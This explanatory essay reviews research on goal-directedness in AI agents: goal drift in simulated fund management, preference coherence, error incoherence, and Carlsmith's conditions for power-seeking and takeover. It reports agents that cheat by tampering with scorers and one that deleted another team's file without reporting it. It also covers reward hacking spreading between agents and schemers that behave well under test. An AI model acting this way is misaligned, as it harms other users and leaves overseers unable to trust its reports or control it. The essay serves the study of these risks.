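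An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a colour, the agent came to value that colour more and learned to value the new shape much less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young built a simple model to predict all this from an agent's training alone. It describes each agent with ten numbers, from which it calculates a value for every colour and shape. An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If two objects have values a and b, the chance that the agent reaches the first one is

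eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level, about 1.43, and divides the increase between colour and shape according to how readily the network learns each. If an earlier stage has already made the colour valuable, there is less left for the shape to gain. Psychologists know this effect in animals as blocking, and a well-known theory of conditioning that Robert Rescorla helped to develop predicts it.

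The table shows the values that the fitted model gives if each stage of training continues until they settle.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 |

In the second row, a red cross is worth 1.43 and a red diamond 1.86. The model therefore predicts that this agent will choose its old goal over the one it was trained on most recently in about 61% of the runs where it reaches either.

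In 87.7% of pairs with a clear favourite across all agents, the model correctly identified the object that the agent reached more often. A version based only on the last stage of training did so in 77.3%. Without the runs in which the agent reached neither object, the figures are 79.0% and 71.7%. A version given both goals but not their order was almost as accurate as the full model, at 87.1%, so order explains little overall, although it has large effects in some cases.

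Brown and Young had fitted the model to these same agents, which would normally make its error look too low. But its error hardly rose when they tested it on agents it hadn't been fitted to. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the behavior of agents with two stages with about half the error of a baseline that treats every outcome as equally likely.

Each agent had only one training run, and all of them used the same kind of image network, which was already known to favour shape over colour. Language models also go through several stages of training, but nobody can list the features of their goals the way one can list colours and shapes. Still, as in these agents, a later stage of training probably adds to a language model's earlier goals rather than simply replacing them.

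### Goals that come from a prompt

A language-model agent usually gets its immediate goal from a prompt, so it doesn't have to infer that goal from rewards. It can still stray from the goal during a long task, a problem researchers call goal drift.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, set the model's goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. For 30 simulated quarters, the model received news stories and emails that favoured the opposing goal. These contained complaints and arguments, but no instruction to change the goal. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget that went to stocks that fit the assigned goal. A model that put 80% into these stocks without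 pressure and 60% with it had a drift of 0.2.

All four models drifted from their goals. With a plain prompt, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt describing the goal as the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest version of the test.

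Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without extended reasoning. They ran each test ten times. When told to maximise profits, all the newer models showed zero drift over 30 quarters, apart from brief fluctuations. The scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025 because the new prompt was even more explicit than the strong one used then, but the older GPT-4o-mini still drifted under it.

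The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 quarters in which it had drifted towards low emissions. The system prompt still said to maximise profits. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, which had both resisted the emails, now continued the drift. Qwen3-235B wrote about the fund's "commitment to sustainability". With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profits. Results varied a lot between runs for most of the models. Every takeover in this test also continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the ranking might have been different with another one.

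In a harder version, the prompt told the agent to take a detour, cutting emissions until the fund met a target, and then to switch to profits. GPT-4o-mini ran the fund during the detour and for ten quarters afterward, and then a newer model took over. After a 32-quarter detour, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old low-emission ones. Qwen3-235B did the same in a run it had handled from the start. It noted that the old stocks were dragging down returns, but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the model to use its entire budget, but the model could equally have had the right goal and pursued it half-heartedly.

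Even the clearer cases may not involve a change of goal. The record looked like the model's own earlier work, and it included messages praising the fund's new direction. A new manager who found such a file might reasonably suspect the written instructions were out of date. Researchers could test this explanation by telling the model that another program had made the earlier trades by mistake. If the drift then stopped, the model had probably misjudged what its employer wanted.

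A general tendency to obey the system prompt doesn't explain which models drifted from their goal. When the system prompt set profit as the goal and the user directly asked for low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B did so the next most often, even though it drifted in several other tests, while the Gemini models usually followed the user.

Drift also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told models to put insured patients first, nearly all returned to that goal after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably. This was a simpler sorting task with only five runs per test. Drift here meant treating the sickest patients first, so a low score isn't clearly desirable.

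### Flexibility in pursuit of the wrong goal

The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 different levels and learned to cope with almost any arrangement of obstacles. They didn't learn to pursue the coin, because its position never varied. Training a terminal agent on broken tools and locked directories has the same limitation. If "do what the user asked" and "make the tests pass" earn the same reward in every task, these obstacles make the agent better at achieving whichever goal it has learned, but they don't teach it which one to pursue.

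Flexible planning makes matters worse when an agent has the wrong goal. Suppose the delivery firm enters a wrong address for 100 parcels, and a road on the usual route is closed on 20 of those trips. The courier with the recording takes 80 parcels to the wrong door and gets stuck with the other 20. The courier with the map takes all 100 to the wrong door because it can route around the closure. Each stranded van is a nuisance, but it also gives someone a reason to check the address.

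Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about more capable systems. Incompetence leads to accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about outcomes as bad as its abilities allow. The worst outcome in CoinRun was a missed coin, so the experiment shows how the failure arises but not how much harm it could do.

Flexibility can also help an agent return to the right goal. In one of Menon's tests, a model pursued profits for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profits. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually noticed the change. In one run it wrote, "OH NO! I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and began selling its high-emission stocks.

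Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that never drifts could be harder to correct if its goal is wrong. But an agent can resist pressure without resisting correction. For example, GPT-5.1 ignored stakeholders' complaints for 30 quarters but changed its goal immediately when the system prompt changed.

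## What the criteria imply about more advanced systems

In the investment simulations, GPT-5.1 kept its goal under pressure and gave it up when its instructions changed. Many safety researchers expect more advanced systems to pursue goals at least as reliably in almost any environment, and worry that people won't have chosen all of those goals. Their argument has four steps, each of which depends on some of Ngo's six traits:

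1. Developers train AI systems on long, varied tasks, which favours systems that plan, judge plans by their outcomes and revise them (planning, consequentialism and flexibility).
2. A system that has learned to do this in many environments can also do it in new ones (flexibility, to a higher degree).
3. The goal it learned carries over too, in some form, and may grow in scope (scale, and enough self-awareness to see that its actions affect the wider world).
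4. The system keeps working towards that goal without getting in its own way (coherence).

Ngo made a similar argument in 2020 as part of a larger case that AI could take control of humanity's future. At the end of *AGI Safety from First Principles*, he ranked the claims in that case by his confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He was most confident that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, and least confident that such AI will consist of autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, which is roughly what the four steps try to establish. He also suspected that he had relied too much on comparisons with humans.

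### Whether training produces agents

Ngo argued that even an intelligent system becomes goal-directed only if its training selects for it. The human visual system does useful work without itself being goal-directed, and he could imagine language models that answered questions no human could while having none of the six traits. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. People find research hard but have goals without effort, so a machine that does research may be easier to build than one that has goals.

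But he also thought that a lot of training would select for agency. In a rich simulated world, or even a very long conversation, a system that considers the distant effects of its actions will usually do better than one that doesn't. Competition between systems strengthens this selection, because opponents keep spoiling each other's plans. Companies would also pay more for a system that can work out for itself how to do a broad task. And an agent able to modify itself would have a reason to become more agentic, since that would help it achieve its goals.

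Carlsmith makes the commercial argument more firmly in an essay on when AI would seek power. Companies want AI that can finish a week-long coding project or design and run an experiment. To do either, a system has to make plans, act on them and care about the result in at least a functional sense. He thinks existing agents meet many of these conditions.

In a 2019 essay, Shah argued that the commercial argument is weaker than it seems. People want the human and the machine to achieve something together, so the machine doesn't need a long-term goal of its own. For example, a person could choose a task each morning, and the system could plan only as far as that evening. He conceded that the more capable the machine is, the more its user gains by also delegating larger decisions. He also didn't think the arrangement was necessarily safe, since a very capable system could do a lot of harm in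 a day.

Since then, developers have built agents for the kind of work Carlsmith describes. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and co-authors introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The client's brief sets the goal in these projects, so the scores don't show what an agent would pursue without one. But they are good evidence that training can produce systems able to carry out long, varied work, and that companies are competing to build them.

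Ngo's doubts about the first step therefore matter less than they did in 2020. Developers can still build a very intelligent system with little agency, but market demand is leading companies to build more agentic ones.

### What carries over

Flexibility already carries over to new situations to some extent. GPT-5.5 still completed most terminal tasks when a hidden change broke the usual method, although the success rates of several weaker models fell by more than half. Results on the Remote Labor Index also suggest that flexibility carries over, because freelance projects differ from one another far more than the levels of a game do.

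Goals are harder to assess. Ngo expected an agent to frame its goals in whatever concepts it has, and these might refer to events in the world, to rules or to its own thinking. If those concepts extend to new situations, the goals will too. An agent trained in a simulation might treat real objects as it treated their simulated counterparts. One always rewarded for gathering resources might come to seek as many as possible, and one trained against rivals might try to outcompete them on any scale.

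Ngo's main precedent is humans. Evolution shaped people in small groups and did not select for caring about distant continents or future centuries, yet some people devote their lives to changing the whole world. Ngo also expected developers to encourage AIs' goals to grow in scope this way, because an AI that ran a company would have to weigh worldwide effects over years or decades.

The precedent is suggestive, but it is a single, unusual case. People get many of their largest ambitions from religions, states and sciences that took thousands of years to build, and most people still spend most of their effort on their own lives and the people around them. In the experiments on goal misgeneralisation, goals did carry over in an altered form, but "go right" is no more ambitious than "get the coin". The closest example of a goal becoming more ambitious was the agent that learned to collect keys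 when they were scarce and kept collecting them when it had more than it could use.

Across tasks, current agents seem to retain a way of satisfying whatever is scoring them. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scorer or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

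Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The strongest models are among those that cheat least, which is evidence against the idea that greater ability by itself brings worse goals. It is weaker evidence that their goals are good, because an agent that can do the task properly has less need to cheat.

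Cheating can also carry over to tasks where nobody has demonstrated it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) showed some agents a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, then gave them a new problem and an empty record of other agents' work. On the new problem, 70% of these agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

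There is decent evidence that learned goals carry over to new environments and can differ from the intended ones. The argument that they grow to the scale Ngo had in mind still relies mostly on analogy.

### Stable preferences

A system could have a large goal and never get far with it, because it keeps changing its mind. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for signs of a stable set of preferences in 23 language models. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

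P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a kayak has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

Such a function predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles like the one in the fruit-swapping example. The largest models produced a cycle in less than 1% of all groups of three outcomes, whereas random answers would produce one in a quarter of them. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their own highest-rated option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also tended to rate a future lower the more it would reverse their current preferences, although Mazeika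 and colleagues stress that this doesn't show models resisting change.

The findings above concern what models say they prefer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start on whichever task they chose. Cycles again became rarer as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.67 for choices between questions to answer. Some weaker models strongly favoured an option because of its position, which creates cycles. Without those models, the correlation was still −0.60 for questions, but only −0.25 for tasks from real occupations, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, reasonably, because choosing by position is also incoherent. However, part of the trend in those results comes from more capable models losing a crude bias, which falls far short of acquiring a goal.

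They also found preferences that nobody seems to have trained on purpose. Models chose the shorter of two versions more often for dull tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative tasks of the same length. The difference was larger in more capable models. A preference like this could compete with the user's goal, so more coherent preferences don't necessarily make an agent pursue its assigned goal more reliably.

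A system can also have a preference without working to satisfy it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models consistently ranked outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. A utility function fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4% of the others on average. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome if it won.

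If the rankings worked as goals, models should have written better when they stood to gain an outcome they ranked highly. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the writing done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred writing done under a plain instruction to try hard 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve. The models didn't ignore the sponsor, since they wrote worse when it would fund something harmful than when no sponsor was mentioned.

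This is the best evidence against reading too much into the utility functions. In Ngo's terms, the models could rank outcomes, but the ranking didn't make them consequentialist about their writing. But the test covers only single pieces of text, and an agent choosing between long plans may use its preferences more. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that utilities inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences do.

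### Unstable errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached coherence from the opposite direction, by looking at how models fail. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. The measure of incoherence is variance divided by error.

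Suppose a delivery van should stop at number 12. If it always stops three doors too far on, as if the driver had the wrong address, its squared error is 9 and all of it is bias, so its incoherence is 0. If it stops three doors short half the time and three doors too far the other half, as if the driver had the right address but couldn't find it, its squared error is also 9. But its average position is exactly right, so all of the error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

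The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became less systematic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because hard tasks take longer, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both were about equally accurate.

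Size had no such consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more systematic on easy questions and, though the results were very noisy, less systematic on the hardest. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, as if they learned what to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

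Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that their measure of incoherence gives only the share of error that is random. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, though it would hardly ever be wrong. He also read most of the results on model size as showing that larger models are equally or more coherent. One of the researchers replied that they had caused confusion by using the word "coherence" in a narrower sense, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

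The finding about long reasoning, which Hägele and colleagues call their most robust, has held up better, but *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for part of it. A short line of reasoning might make only one answer to a question look plausible, while longer ones could support several. The spread in answers would then come from the question and reveal little about the model.

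RobertM also objected that the analysis assumes there are no schemers, systems that hide their real aims. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, answered that a schemer would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, so its errors would count as bias. That is true once the schemer acts on its aims, but one that behaves perfectly during the test makes no errors for the method to measure.

Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into two gaps, a less noticed distinction that does more to limit their conclusion. The first gap is between a system's average behaviour and its training objective, and the second is between that objective and what people intended. They think the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which had answer keys or tests. They worry that it will come to dominate where developers have specified the objective badly, because more capable systems will make fewer errors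 of the other kinds. If they are right, a very capable system with a badly chosen training objective should fail systematically.

### Why both findings can be true

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more orderly preferences, and Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more random over long stretches of work. These findings don't conflict, because the first study pooled each model's answers to the same question, which averages out the variation that the second study measured.

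Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, each in 80% of runs. Its pooled preferences are stable and form a perfect ranking, but it acts on them unreliably. If a task requires ten separate choices of this kind, the model will follow its ranking throughout in only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of attempts.

The argument about advanced systems depends on how reliably an agent stays on course, which neither study measures directly. The incoherence score shows only how much of the remaining error is random, not how often the agent goes off course in total. The Remote Labor Index is more relevant, because an agent can't go from completing one project in 40 to completing two in five while going off course as often as before, although better skills must also explain much of the rise.

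Gray Swan's averages can easily conceal coherence in an agent's behavior. An agent that cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would have a cheating rate of 8%, as would an agent that cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario. The first pattern suggests a stable tendency triggered by certain situations, while the second suggests occasional lapses. Publishing the rates for each scenario would show which pattern an agent follows.

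### How much coherence power-seeking needs

Carlsmith asks for less than perfect coherence. He thinks an AI must meet several conditions to seek power in the way that worries safety researchers. It must be able to search for plans and choose between them, and its behaviour in the case at hand must come from that planning. The plans it considers must include some that involve seizing power. It must care about some outcome over a long enough period to gain the power and use it. It also needs "adequate execution coherence", meaning it carries out its chosen plan without abandoning or undermining it in pursuit of other priorities.

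A system can meet this last condition without having a single utility function. People with inconsistent preferences about food, money and sleep still carry out long plans, such as finishing a degree or robbing a bank. Similarly, a system whose errors are mostly random could still carry out a harmful plan if it noticed and corrected its mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance, but they note that an agent often can't undo an action in the real world and try again. An agent's ability to recover from its mistakes is therefore more directly relevant to this condition than the consistency of its preferences.

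Even an agent that meets all these conditions needs a good enough reason to seize power. Instrumental convergence supplies some reason, but Carlsmith argues that it has to outweigh everything else the agent cares about. He gives no formula, but the factors he lists fit together roughly like this:

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Here p is the chance of success, A is how much the agent values the power it would gain, I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, F is how much it dislikes failing, and S is how satisfied it is with its best alternative.

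In Carlsmith's example, an employee could steal $10 million from her company and has an even chance of getting away with it. Suppose she values the money at 100, lying and stealing at −30, getting caught at −60, and keeping her job at 10. Stealing is then worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 60 = 5, which is less than her job is worth, so she stays honest. If her chance of success rises to 90% and her motives stay the same, stealing is worth 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 60 = 57, and she takes the money.

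Good behaviour in today's systems is limited evidence about their successors, because a more capable system may have the same preferences but a better chance of gaining power if it tried. A superintelligence could take over easily and in many different ways. It would have little risk of failure to weigh, and it could look for a route its inhibitions didn't rule out, so even a mild interest in power might be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a system could reach that position, but he thinks people may well be able to prevent it.

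He expects advanced systems to meet the conditions on agency by default, because companies are trying to build systems that meet them. He is less sure about the time horizon. He sees no strong commercial argument for AI that optimises over an unlimited future, and many useful tasks end too soon for seizing power to help with them. A long horizon could still arise by accident. For example, a system trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm centuries from now.

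### Leaving out a trait

If dangerous goal-directedness requires several traits together, developers could try to build systems that lack one of them. Carlsmith thinks people can probably get a lot of useful work from such systems.

A question-answering system can work without planning or consequentialism. It produces an answer without choosing among answers based on what people will do with them. Someone else then has to act on the answer. Ngo suspected that a system with the goal of helping people understand the world would be more useful than one that only answers accurately, so customers might prefer the riskier product. A simple program can also restore the missing traits by repeatedly querying the system for the next step, carrying it out and reporting the result. Carlsmith similarly applies his conditions to the whole agent when it is assembled from separate modules.

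Short-horizon training limits scale. Developers reward the system only for what happens soon after it acts, so training gives it no reason to prepare for the distant future. In Carlsmith's example, an AI has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into more computers might help in principle, but there wouldn't be time. The drawback of this design is that the system loses the ability to do work whose benefits arrive late, such as helping a company grow over five years.

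Training in short episodes also makes large-scale goals less likely but doesn't rule them out. Ngo pointed out that all training is small in scale compared with the tasks people care about, so any large-scale goals would arise through generalisation. And if each short run leaves notes for the next, the chain of runs may pursue something that no single run would. The models that took over an investment fund from GPT-4o-mini continued its drift based only on the record it left.

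Taylor's quantilizer keeps all six traits but weakens one of them, consequentialism. Suppose it picks at random from the top 5% of plans, and one plan in 10,000 would do serious harm. Even if every harmful plan ranks in the top 5%, the quantilizer picks one only 0.0001/0.05 = 0.2% of the time. A system that always takes the highest-ranked plan might pick a harmful one every time.

This protection makes the chosen plan somewhat worse on average, and the risk of harm still accumulates with repeated use. After 500 independent choices at that rate, the chance that at least one chosen plan was harmful is about 63%. The calculation also assumes that harmful plans are rare among those the system considers, but a more inventive planner might think of many more of them.

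Flexible planning doesn't require a large-scale goal, at least in simple systems. The courier with the map can find a way around any closure, but its goal is only to reach the door. A coding agent could likewise try one approach after another for an afternoon without having any goal for the next day. Developers could check for this with something like outcome devaluation. They could offer the agent an action that slightly slows today's task but makes next week's much easier, then vary how much easier. If the agent never chooses that action, however large the benefit, its choices probably don't depend on next week's task.

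Limiting the scale of a system's goals in this way removes most of its reason to gather power, but does little to prevent harm it causes while pursuing them. For example, the agent that deleted another team's file was only trying to free some disk space.
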